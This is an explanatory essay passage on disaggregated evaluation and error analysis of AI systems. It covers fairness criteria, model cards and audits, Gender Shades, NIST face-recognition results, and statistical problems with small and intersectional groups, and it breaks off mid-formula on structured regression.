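# Breaking Down AI Errors by Group, and the Limits of Auditing General-Purpose Models

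## What it means to break a model's errors down by group

A disaggregated evaluation measures a machine-learning model's performance separately for each group of people, while an ordinary evaluation gives one average for everyone in the test data. The groups may be based on age, sex, race, language, disability or a combination of these. Error analysis is the related task of examining the model's mistakes to learn what they have in common and what causes them. Researchers apply both to face recognition, speech recognition, medical risk scores and language models, because a model that works well on average can still work badly for some of the people who depend on it.

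### How an average hides a group

Suppose a hospital uses software to read scans and flag patients who may have a certain illness. Staff test it on 1,000 patients whose diagnoses they already know, and it classifies 950 of them correctly, an accuracy of 95%. It classifies only 70 of the 100 patients over 75 correctly, compared with 880 of the 900 younger patients (97.8%). The older patients are 10% of the test group but account for 30 of the 50 errors. The software is more than thirteen times as likely to be wrong about an older patient as about a younger one (30% against 2.2%).

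The total is a weighted average: 0.9 × 97.8% + 0.1 × 70% = 95%. Each group affects it in proportion to its size, so the smaller the group, the worse its results can get before anyone watching the total would notice. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of a system that is right on all 90 examples from one group and wrong on all 10 from another. It scores 90%, though it is useless to the second group. The average also depends on who is in the test. If half the hospital's patients were over 75, the software would score 84% with the same accuracy for each group.

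Real gaps like this are common. Barocas and colleagues cite a study that tested six object-recognition systems on photographs of household goods from fifty countries. All six did substantially worse on pictures from lower-income countries and households. They also cite the Gender Shades study, which found that commercial software that guesses gender from faces had especially high error rates for darker-skinned women.

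### Kinds of error

Accuracy lumps together mistakes that have very different consequences. It can even reward a model that does nothing: software that always predicts "no fatal accident" will nearly always be right, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. So the next step is to split each group's results by what was true and what the model predicted. For the invented hospital:

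| Patients | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or younger | 90 | 10 | 10 | 790 | 900 |
| Over 75 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 100 |

The true positive rate, also known as recall or sensitivity, is the share of ill patients whom the software flags. It is 90 out of 100 for the younger patients (90%) and 20 out of 40 for the older ones (50%). The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the software flags by mistake. It is 10 out of 800 for the younger patients (about 1%) and 10 out of 60 for the older ones (17%). Precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill, which is 90 out of 100 for the younger patients (90%) and 20 out of 30 for the older ones (67%). The software therefore misses half of the ill older patients, and it sends a far larger share of healthy patients for unnecessary follow-up in the older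 group than in the younger one.

The most important of these numbers depends on the use. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who testified to a US Senate subcommittee in 2024, gave the example of cancer detection. If the aim is to limit harm to women from wrong results, comparing recall by gender may be more useful than comparing precision, because recall is the share of actual cancers that the model finds. In written testimony, *Oversight of AI* (2024), Mitchell asked legislators not to make "accuracy" the legally required measure.

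Many models give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. If a model is calibrated, users can read its scores as probabilities, so 80% of patients with a score of 0.8 should turn out to be ill. Like overall accuracy, overall calibration can hide errors within a group. Suppose the hospital's software attaches the figure 85% to every flag. Of the 130 patients it flags, 110 (84.6%) are ill, so the figure is almost exactly right overall. But it is too low for the younger patients flagged, of whom 90% are ill, and much too high for the older ones, of whom 67% are ill. A doctor who relies on it will be overconfident about the older patients.

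All these figures are estimates from a sample. A confidence interval is the range of true values that are plausible given the sample, usually computed so that about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. For the 70% accuracy measured on 100 older patients, the interval runs from roughly 60% to 79%.

### Three criteria of group fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness between groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce them to three basic ideas, each of which requires some statistic to be equal across groups.

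Demographic parity requires an equal rate of positive predictions across groups, whether or not the predictions are correct. The hospital software fails this test because it flags 11% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, but that isn't necessarily a problem, since older patients are ill more often. The criterion has more appeal in hiring, where one might argue that all groups have an equal claim to the jobs. But a company could satisfy it by hiring at the same rate from two groups while choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other, and the second group would then look worse on the job. The textbook also applies the criterion to US credit data from 2003, where equal approval rates led to very unequal mistakes. Among people who later fell seriously behind on their debts, the share approved was more than three times as high for Black people as for Asian people.

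Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group, and the hospital software meets neither requirement. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the same true positive rate. The usual objection is that when one group has the illness more often than another, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so enforcing equality can make results worse for some group than they need to be. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that the criterion draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes, and that publishing error rates by group gives developers a reason to collect better data and build better models. Their reply seems to be a stronger argument for measuring the gap in error rates than for eliminating it.

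Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. For example, a score of 0.8 should correspond to an 80% chance of illness among both older and younger patients. Ordinary training often comes close to this if the model can detect group membership from the data, so requiring calibration may change little.

In most real situations these criteria conflict. Suppose engineers repair the hospital software until it has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, so that equalized odds holds. Among the younger patients it now flags 90 who are ill and 40 who are healthy, a precision of 69%. Among the older patients it flags 36 who are ill and 3 who are healthy, a precision of 92%. A flag means something different in each group, and the flagging rates, 14% and 39%, are still far apart. The cause lies in the formula for precision, where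 *p* is the share of the group that is ill, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate:

precision = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

With both rates fixed, precision increases with *p*, and *p* is 11% in one group and 40% in the other. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, no two of the three criteria can hold together when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, apart from special cases such as a useless or perfect score. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to Fairlearn, an open-source package for measuring such gaps, traces the conflict to different understandings of fairness. Mathematics can't settle that disagreement, so anyone who calls a model fair has to say which criterion it meets.

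### What a gap does to people

The harm depends on what the model is for. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works less well for some people. One study that Barocas and colleagues cite found much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers in five commercial speech-recognition systems. Black speakers can still use these systems, but they have to repeat and correct themselves. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) counts that extra effort as a harm in its own right.

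An allocation harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or opportunity. The standard example is software that selected patients for a programme of extra care. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients in comparable health, which made them less likely to be selected.

A representational harm is a harm in how a system portrays people. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) describes a search engine that returned pornographic sites for the query "Black girls" but not for "white girls".

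Counting errors by group works better for some of these harms than for others. A tester can count the wrong words in a speech transcript because there is a right answer, but a demeaning search result is not an error in that sense. Barocas and colleagues leave stereotyping and demeaning outputs outside the scope of disaggregated evaluation. Fairlearn likewise describes its tools as best suited to harms of allocation and quality of service, because these are the easiest to measure. That excludes a lot for a language model, which often writes about people. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) lists representational harm separately for such models and adds "capability fairness", which means that performance on any task should be equal across groups unless a difference is justified. According to the paper, capability tests are easier to build but somewhat removed from real-world outcomes.

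### Model cards, internal tests and audits

Reporting by group became a documentation norm after *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed it. A model card is a one- or two-page record that accompanies a trained model and lists its intended uses, out-of-scope uses, and test results for each relevant group, with confidence intervals where possible. The precedents came from outside computing. The US Food and Drug Administration has required clinical trial results by age, race and gender since 1998, and crash tests began to include dummies with female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

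The proposal also asks for results by intersectional subgroup, meaning people who share two or more attributes. It cites a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. A sample card for a smile detector shows a milder version of this problem. The detector missed men's smiles more often than women's, but for older men in particular it often reported smiles that were not there.

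A developer writes its own model card, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that the card's usefulness depends on the writer's integrity. An audit should reduce that dependence. It is a structured test of a system against a stated standard, with a result that others are meant to rely on. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) observes that people use the word "audit" for many different kinds of evaluation, and argues that an effective external audit must reach a verdict, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. Barocas and colleagues don't use the word for their own subject. They write that in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed parties and responsibilities, and that it covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. A breakdown of errors by group would be one component of such an audit.

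A developer uses internal tests to decide what to fix and whether to release a model, and may never publish the results. Insiders can see more of the model than external auditors, who, as Raji and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, typically have access only to its outputs and not to the training data or intermediate versions. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", since a company that judges whether its system is safe to release also profits from releasing it.

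Outsiders can take part in a test without making it independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) say an independent evaluator must have freedom from undue influence over methods and findings, the means to run and repeat the tests, and institutional support to continue over time. In a joint international test of AI agents in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself.

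### One task or any task

The smile detector has a single task, and its card lists the intended uses, such as finding cheerful photographs in an album, and excludes judging people's emotions. A tester knows what goes in, what should come out and roughly whose faces will be in the pictures. The maker of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, offers it for many tasks without listing them all. The same model may draft a letter for one person and answer a medical question for another. Brundage and colleagues contrast the most capable AI systems, which are entering many sectors at once, with earlier technologies like cars and aircraft, which entered well-defined domains.

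Mitchell goes further and calls "general purpose" a myth. On this view, the label means only that nobody has specified the tasks, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will work for all of them. Even if "myth" is too strong, unspecified tasks make a model hard to test. Mitchell advises drawing up a grid before choosing groups and measures, with the people who use or are affected by a system along one side and the contexts of use, intended and unintended, along the other. This is manageable for a smile detector, but critics of general-purpose audits doubt that anyone could complete the grid for a large language model.

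Two questions remain. The first is how well the method works where it applies, meaning whether it identifies the groups a model serves badly, measures the gaps reliably and helps find their causes. The second is whether any such audit can cover all the people and uses that a general-purpose model serves.

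## Choosing groups, metrics and test data

Anyone comparing error rates must first decide whose errors to count, what counts as an error and where the test cases will come from. Any of these decisions can change the result. Barocas and colleagues discuss them in order, using software that analyses faces as their running example. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of such software, is a good one to follow because it explains most of its choices. It tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify the person in a photograph as a woman or a man.

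### People and groups

A tester first needs to know what the test is for. Testers use exploratory evaluations to look for gaps worth investigating, and confirmatory ones to test a hypothesis stated in advance. A confirmatory evaluation has to account for everything else that could affect performance, which is so difficult that Barocas and colleagues regard most of the famous studies as exploratory. A gap in an exploratory study is a good reason to look closer, but it may be caused by something that is merely correlated with group membership.

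The next step is to list the people the system affects. Those harmed by its mistakes are often not those who buy it. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that built fraud-detection software for companies running money-transfer platforms. The people whose transfers the software might wrongly flag were not the team's customers, and they took no part in the discussions about how to judge it.

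The tester then has to divide these people into groups. Most well-known studies compare a few groups that are already at a disadvantage, because a new gap would add to an existing injustice. But a tester could also group people by glasses, hairstyle, pose or facial expression, which all affect face software. Part of the choice is whether to use social categories, such as race, or observable properties, such as skin tone.

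Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type for three reasons. People who identify as Black in the United States have a wide range of skin tones, so a test set could include many Black people but few with dark skin. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Finally, skin type suggested a possible cause of errors, because default camera settings are designed to expose lighter skin well. But Barocas and colleagues point out that results about an observable property such as skin type don't directly support conclusions about a social category such as race, and people suffer discrimination because of race.

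Buolamwini and Gebru labeled skin type with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. Three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white, so the scale is coarse for the rest of the world. The researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", then combined these with gender to get four intersectional subgroups.

### The measure

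Barocas and colleagues consider an employer that uses face recognition to control a door. A false positive harms the employer by letting a stranger in, while a false negative locks out an employee. They use this case to show why a test that reports only one of the two error rates can miss a gap between groups.

How a tester presents the numbers also matters. If the system's success rate for some group falls from 99% to 98%, few readers will notice, yet twice as many employees in that group can't get to work. Barocas and colleagues therefore favour reporting failures instead of successes. They also compare absolute and relative gaps. If a system fails for 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the absolute gap is only nine percentage points, but failure is ten times as likely for non-binary people.

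Some products have no obvious measure of failure. A team working on text prediction told Madaio and colleagues that their company usually judged the feature by how often users accepted its suggestions. A group might often accept poor suggestions, so the team invented new measures of quality. On the fraud-detection project, the dispute over measures "came close to becoming a literal fight". The fraud specialists wanted a strict model, but the business side didn't want to flag nearly every client and got its way.

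Buolamwini and Gebru had a simpler task, since each guess was right or wrong, but their terminology can mislead. They define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, another name for precision. The published totals add up only if the error rate is the share of each group that the software misclassified, which is the natural way to read their results.

### The test data

Test data can come from four kinds of source, and Barocas and colleagues find problems with all of them:

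| Source | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| An existing dataset | Fast and cheap | Often has few people from small groups, no group labels and no way to contact anyone in it |
| Websites and other public sources | The tester can pick sources that balance the groups | The people in the data have rarely agreed to the test, and someone has to label them |
| Records of the system in use | They reflect the real users and conditions | Some groups may be scarce, and other influences are hard to separate out |
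| New data from volunteers | The tester can balance groups, ask people about themselves, get consent and pay them | Slow and expensive, and it puts a burden on groups that are already disadvantaged |

Buolamwini and Gebru began with existing datasets. In IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the 500 people, or about 22. In Adience, a larger set, the share was 7.4%. Neither set had enough darker-skinned women for a useful comparison, so they built their own dataset from the websites of national parliaments.

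The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark contains portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). These countries were chosen because they had many women in parliament and populations towards opposite ends of the skin-tone range. Of the people in the benchmark, 21.3% are darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men. Members of parliament are public figures, and the governments had posted their portraits under permissive licences.

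Another advantage of official portraits is that the sitters face the camera in steady light with a neutral expression or a smile, so pose and lighting can't explain much of a gap between groups. But a test that holds a factor constant can't show whether that factor affects some groups more than others. For example, poor lighting makes face-detection software fail more often on darker skin than on lighter skin, and a test in good light won't reveal that. Buolamwini and Gebru called their sample "optimistic" and expected more errors on everyday photographs. They did not control for age, glasses, hairstyle or image resolution.

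A more thorough test would include a range of lighting, poses and ages within every group. Barocas and colleagues say this gives the firmest conclusions, but the number of combinations grows quickly and each one needs enough people. A test on stored photographs also leaves out the people who work with the software. A guard at the employer's door may overrule the system, and only a test on site will show whether the guard corrects its mistakes or adds to them.

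### Who belongs to which group

The most direct way to find out which groups people belong to is to ask them. Asking is especially important where official records may be wrong, for example about a person who doesn't identify with the gender on their birth certificate. But the tester has to be able to reach people, and some will decline. If those who decline differ from those who answer, the results describe only the people who answered. Barocas and colleagues add that some people may not want the evaluation to happen at all, because a dataset that records group membership can be used against them.

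Annotators can label people from photographs or recordings instead. For the parliamentary portraits, three annotators, including the two authors, labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type labels. The gender labels came from names, titles such as "Mr" or "Ms", and appearance. Labels like these record how a person looks to someone else. That may be what the tester needs to check how software handles dark skin, but it is a poor guide to identity. Annotators also make mistakes near the boundaries between categories. Merging six skin types into two removes most of these mistakes, but not those between types III and IV.

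An organisation that has people's names and addresses but no record of their race can estimate it. The usual method in the United States starts from census figures on how common each group is among people with a given surname, then adjusts for where the person lives. Suppose 60% of people with some surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. One of them lives in a district that is home to 1 in 1,000 of the country's group A members and 4 in 1,000 of its group B members. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for B, so the probability that this person belongs to B is 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%. A tester who labels all such people "B" will mislabel 27% of them. Mislabelled people are mainly those whose surname or neighbourhood is unusual for their group, and they may also differ from the rest of the group in other ways, such as income.

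Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a model fails for 30% of group A and 10% of group B, and one in five people under each label really belongs to the other group. The tester will measure an error rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% for A and 14% for B, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the shares of wrong labels in the two groups. The formula assumes that labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the model's own mistakes. That assumption would fail badly if a tester used commercial face software to fill in missing gender labels, as the results of Gender Shades make clear.

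### Gender Shades and its re-audit

In April and May 2017 the three products had these error rates on the parliamentary portraits, as Buolamwini and Gebru reported:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

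Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the sample but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Comparing error rates by gender or skin tone alone would have shown a much milder problem. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, about half its rate for darker-skinned women. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so it would be misleading to summarize its results as "worse for darker skin".

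These figures are now out of date. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, to roughly 2% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Overall error also fell, so the companies had not achieved this by making the software worse for everyone else.

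The re-audit also covered two companies that the original study had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. Public naming probably helped the named companies do better, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so we can't tell how much those two had improved without being named. The named companies could also have tuned their products to faces like those in the benchmark.

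Publishing the details of a test lets others check it, but it also has risks. ProPublica, a US newsroom, released the data and code behind its study of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and many researchers then disputed or refined the findings. Buolamwini and Gebru restricted their portraits to non-commercial research because they feared misuse, so companies that wanted to check their own products had to build a replica, as IBM did. IBM then announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only guesses that its software made with at least 99% confidence, which matters when comparing this figure with the 17% in the re-audit.

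### Face recognition in 2026

Guessing gender is a different task from recognising a person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests two kinds of recognition software. One-to-one software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a traveller presents a passport. One-to-many software searches a database for a face. Both produce a similarity score and declare a match if it exceeds a threshold.

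Face recognition is now very accurate on average, but error rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) says that a recent leading algorithm will always find the right person if the photograph is good and the database contains a recent enough picture, but lists demographic differences among the exceptions. For example, when a one-to-one algorithm with a single worldwide threshold compared pairs of different men aged 20 to 35 from the same country, it wrongly declared a match in about 1 in 24,000 pairs for Poland, 1 in 1,600 for Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for Ghana. In an example of one-to-many search, the false alarm rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

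Missed matches follow a different pattern. Grother reports that one algorithm, searching for people ten years after their first photograph, missed 15.5% of those first photographed as girls in their early teens and 22.3% of those first photographed as boys of the same age. It worked best for people who were between 30 and 60 in the first photograph, and in that age group it found men more reliably than women.

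These examples describe particular algorithms, and others do better. NIST (2019) found that in one-to-many search the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, so good performance does not require large gaps between groups. For one-to-one software, NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with results for each algorithm, compares false match rates across 50 subgroups defined by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. One of its summary figures is the worst subgroup's rate divided by the best one's, which is easy to understand but depends on only two of the 50 subgroups.

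### From a gap to its cause

The two kinds of recognition error tend to have different causes. NIST attributes many missed matches to problems with photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, so better lighting would do little to prevent them. They happen because some faces resemble each other and because the developers may have trained the software on too few people from a group.

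Finding the cause of a gap between groups usually requires a further comparison. The African portraits in Gender Shades tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, so image quality might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the 437 South African portraits separately, because these were sharp and consistent and included people with both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this subset and nobody else. The subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few for a precise estimate of their error rate, but the pattern matched the full set. The later re-audit gave stronger evidence, because new software made far fewer mistakes on the same portraits, which must therefore have contained enough information to classify them.

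That still doesn't prove that skin tone itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the training data.

Speech recognition is a clearer example. A typical recogniser has an acoustic model, which interprets the sounds, and a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. The usual measure for the whole system is word error rate, the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The gap between Black and white speakers described earlier comes from a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, who tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The gap could have arisen because the acoustic models handled Black speakers' pronunciation badly, or because the language models were poorly suited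 to their vocabulary and grammar.

As outsiders, the researchers couldn't test the parts separately, but they could compare Black and white people saying the same sequence of words. Suppose a recogniser gets 30% of words wrong for one group and 15% for another in ordinary conversation. If the rates are still 28% and 15% when both groups say identical words, vocabulary and grammar can explain little of the gap. If the rates are 16% and 15%, vocabulary and grammar explain most of it. In the real study the gap persisted with identical words, and Barocas and colleagues write that the researchers could therefore be fairly sure that the acoustic models were the cause. For a developer, this suggests collecting more recordings of Black speakers, whereas a fault in the language model would call for more varied text.

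A test can also miss a cause of errors if it starts too late in the process. Face-recognition software has to detect a face before it can identify it. If the test set contains only faces that some program has already detected, the results will leave out people whose faces that program missed.

When testers can't compare groups directly, they can use a regression model to estimate the effect of group membership while adjusting for factors such as lighting and age, or a decision tree to search for combinations of features with many errors. Neither method can separate the effects of factors that always occur together. If everyone with glasses in the test set also sat in bad light, testers can't tell which of the two caused the errors without taking more photographs.

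### Why groups get left out

All this assumes that the tester is free to choose. Madaio and colleagues studied how companies make these choices in practice. They worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They first interviewed a manager or other member of each team, then ran workshops in which seven of the teams designed an evaluation of their own product. Most of the teams built language software, such as chatbots and text prediction. The study is too small to show how common each problem is, but the participants openly described how groups get left out of evaluations.

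Many teams had no regular contact with the people their product might harm, or with experts on those groups, so they relied on their own experience to decide who was at risk. Company privacy rules also often prevented teams from collecting users' race, age or other attributes, so several considered asking colleagues to volunteer their data instead. One participant pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us".

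Teams also could not test every group on their lists, and the ways they ranked groups tended to favour people who were already well served. Some gave priority to groups for which they had data or expected an easy fix. One team mentioned speakers of British English, who do not seem especially neglected. Others considered which failures would look worst in a headline or go viral, which helps groups that can attract attention. Companies also sorted languages into market tiers and released products for the most profitable languages first. A participant worried that if the software made people more productive, speakers of lower-tier languages would fall further behind while they waited.

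Even the attempts to rank groups by harm were biased toward large groups. Participants proposed multiplying the severity of a problem by the number of people affected, so a serious problem for a small group could rank below a minor one for a large group. One participant asked how to balance severity against numbers, and the workshops produced little agreement on priorities.

The teams had limited time and money to address these problems. A product manager described pressure to release in every language and region at once, with no budget for extra data or labels. Several participants wanted their company to supply a standard list of groups that every team would have to consider. People could then at least see when a team had left out a group, though Madaio and colleagues doubt that one set of categories would suit every country where the products are sold.

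## Estimating error rates for small groups

Dividing test cases among more groups leaves fewer in each. An error rate measured on a few dozen people can be far from the true rate by chance, and a tester who compares many such rates will find large gaps even if the model's true error rate is the same for every group. Several statistical methods can partly correct for this, but they all rely on assumptions that are hardest to check in the smallest groups.

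### How many cases a group needs

Suppose a model fails for 10% of the people in some group, and a tester draws *n* of them at random. The measured error rate will vary from one draw to the next. The standard error is the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the true error rate. About 95% of draws give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, and this distance is called the margin of error. With 45 people, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 45), or 4.5 percentage points, so the margin is nearly 9 points. The tester could easily measure anything from 1% to 19%. To get the margin down to 3 points, the tester needs 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or about 384 people. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

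Only cases that could have produced the error count towards *n*. A model can miss an illness only in someone who is ill, so if one patient in ten is ill, getting 384 useful cases requires testing about 3,840 patients.

The formula also fails when the measured error rate is 0% or 100%. If a model is right five times out of five, the measured error rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, wrongly implying that five cases are enough to establish the true rate exactly. A common alternative is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that is statistically compatible with the result. For five correct answers out of five, the interval for the model's accuracy runs from 57% to 100%.

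Finding a gap is harder than it may seem from these margins. Suppose the tester knows that the overall error rate is 10% and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. In a group of 45, the tester can declare a gap only if there are at least 10 errors. A group with a true error rate of 20%, twice the average, will produce that many only 41% of the time.

Some groups are so small that no result could show a gap. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated when this happens for software that approves or refuses people. If the software refuses 30% of everyone, a group of 10 needs at least six refusals before a tester can call it disadvantaged. If it refuses 90% of everyone, the group needs at least 35 members, even if every member is refused.

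Medical datasets often have groups of this size. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that grades the narrowing of a heart valve from ultrasound scans. Of the 599 labelled scans, 27 came from Black patients, and only five, four and four of those were in the three standard test sets. The model's accuracy for these patients, averaged over the three diagnoses, was 33%, 83% and 67% in the three sets, and the 95% interval ran from 0 to 100%. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence that the model works for Black patients, but they did not conclude that it fails for them.

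### Dependent cases and biased samples

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. The speech-recognition data described earlier contains 4,282 audio snippets, but only 105 people recorded them, and a recogniser that does badly on one snippet from a speaker will probably do badly on the next. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of snippets per speaker and *ρ* is the correlation between snippets from the same person. With 41 snippets per speaker and a correlation of 0.3, the 4,282 snippets carry about as much information as 330 independent ones.

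Treating snippets from the same speaker as independent can change a finding. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence that race and gender had a combined effect on errors beyond their separate effects when they treated every snippet as independent. The separate effects remained when they averaged each speaker's snippets first, but the evidence for a combined effect disappeared.

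The formula also assumes a random sample. In company records, human graders often see conversations because of a complaint or an automatic flag. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, imitated this with a set of chatbot conversations in which users had rated every reply. They drew samples in which replies the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then estimated satisfaction as if the samples were random. The 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Larger samples didn't reduce the bias, and a larger biased sample gives a narrower interval around the wrong number. The researchers therefore recommend probability samples, in which every case has a known chance of selection.

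### How attributes multiply

Two sexes, six ethnic groups, five age bands and three types of insurance make 2 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 180 intersectional subgroups, or cells. At 384 cases per cell, the tester needs about 69,000 cases if they are spread evenly. A random sample would have to be far larger because some combinations are rare. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives an example with 2,520 cells, from six religions, seven races, twenty countries of origin and three sexual orientations.

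Groups quickly become small when a test set is divided by several attributes at once. Herlihy and colleagues used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women. Of those women, 620 were in the oldest age band, and six of the 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by race, age and gender produced 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten patients. Testers usually drop such groups or merge them into a category called "other", which may combine people with little in common.

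Testing many cells also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, a test has a 5% chance of showing a gap where none exists, so 180 tests of a model with no real gaps will produce about nine false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is about one in 10,000. Small groups have the most variable results, so they tend to fill both ends of any ranking from best served to worst.

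### Thirty groups in intensive care

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, October 2026) has all of these problems. The study evaluated a neural network that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. Its data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from one US hospital. The test set contained 4,400 stays, of which 494 ended in death.

They divided the patients by five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance: Medicare (mainly for people over 65), Medicaid (for people on low incomes) and everything else. All 30 combinations occurred, with between 9 and 817 patients each and a median of 45.5. Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model predicted, so the relevant sample size is the number of deaths in each group, which ranged from 1 to 101 with a median of 5. Measured sensitivity ranged from 33% to 100%.

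These are some of the groups, with 95% Wilson intervals:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Predicted | Sensitivity | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, Medicare | 113 | 18 | 17 | 94% | 74–99% |
| Black women, other insurance | 106 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 12–77% |
| Hispanic men, Medicare | 27 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 25–84% |
| White women, Medicaid | 71 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| White men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 79 | 78% | 69–85% |
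| Men of "other" ethnicity, Medicare | 153 | 26 | 26 | 100% | 87–100% |

The most striking contrast is between the two groups of Black women, which the overall figure for Black patients, 80.5%, hides. But the 40% sensitivity in one group is based on five deaths, and one more correct prediction would have raised it to 60%. If the model's true sensitivity were 80% for everyone, a group with five deaths would still score 40% or less about 6% of the time, and many of the 30 groups were about that small. A standard test gives a probability of about 2% for so large a difference by chance, but it assumes we chose this pair before seeing the data. We chose it afterward from 435 possible pairs because it stood out, so the 2% overstates the evidence for a real difference.

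The gap between the last two rows is better supported, because both groups had more deaths and the intervals don't overlap. But it doesn't simply mean that the model served one group better, because the model also wrongly predicted death for 34% of survivors among men of "other" ethnicity on Medicare, compared with 23% among white men on Medicare.

Al Noman and colleagues were cautious about small groups, so they based their main comparison on groups with at least 100 patients and five deaths. Ten of the 30 groups met both thresholds, and none of those ten was Asian or Hispanic.

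### Borrowing strength from other groups

If a group has too few cases to estimate its error rate reliably, a tester can use data from similar groups, which statisticians call borrowing strength. For Black women over 80, results from other Black patients, other women and other patients over 80 all provide some evidence about the error rate.

Herlihy and colleagues do it with a method called structured regression. It starts with the raw error rate of every group and fits a model that builds each rate from parts:

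estimated rate = baseline + effect of race + effect of age + effect of gender + effect of the exact combination

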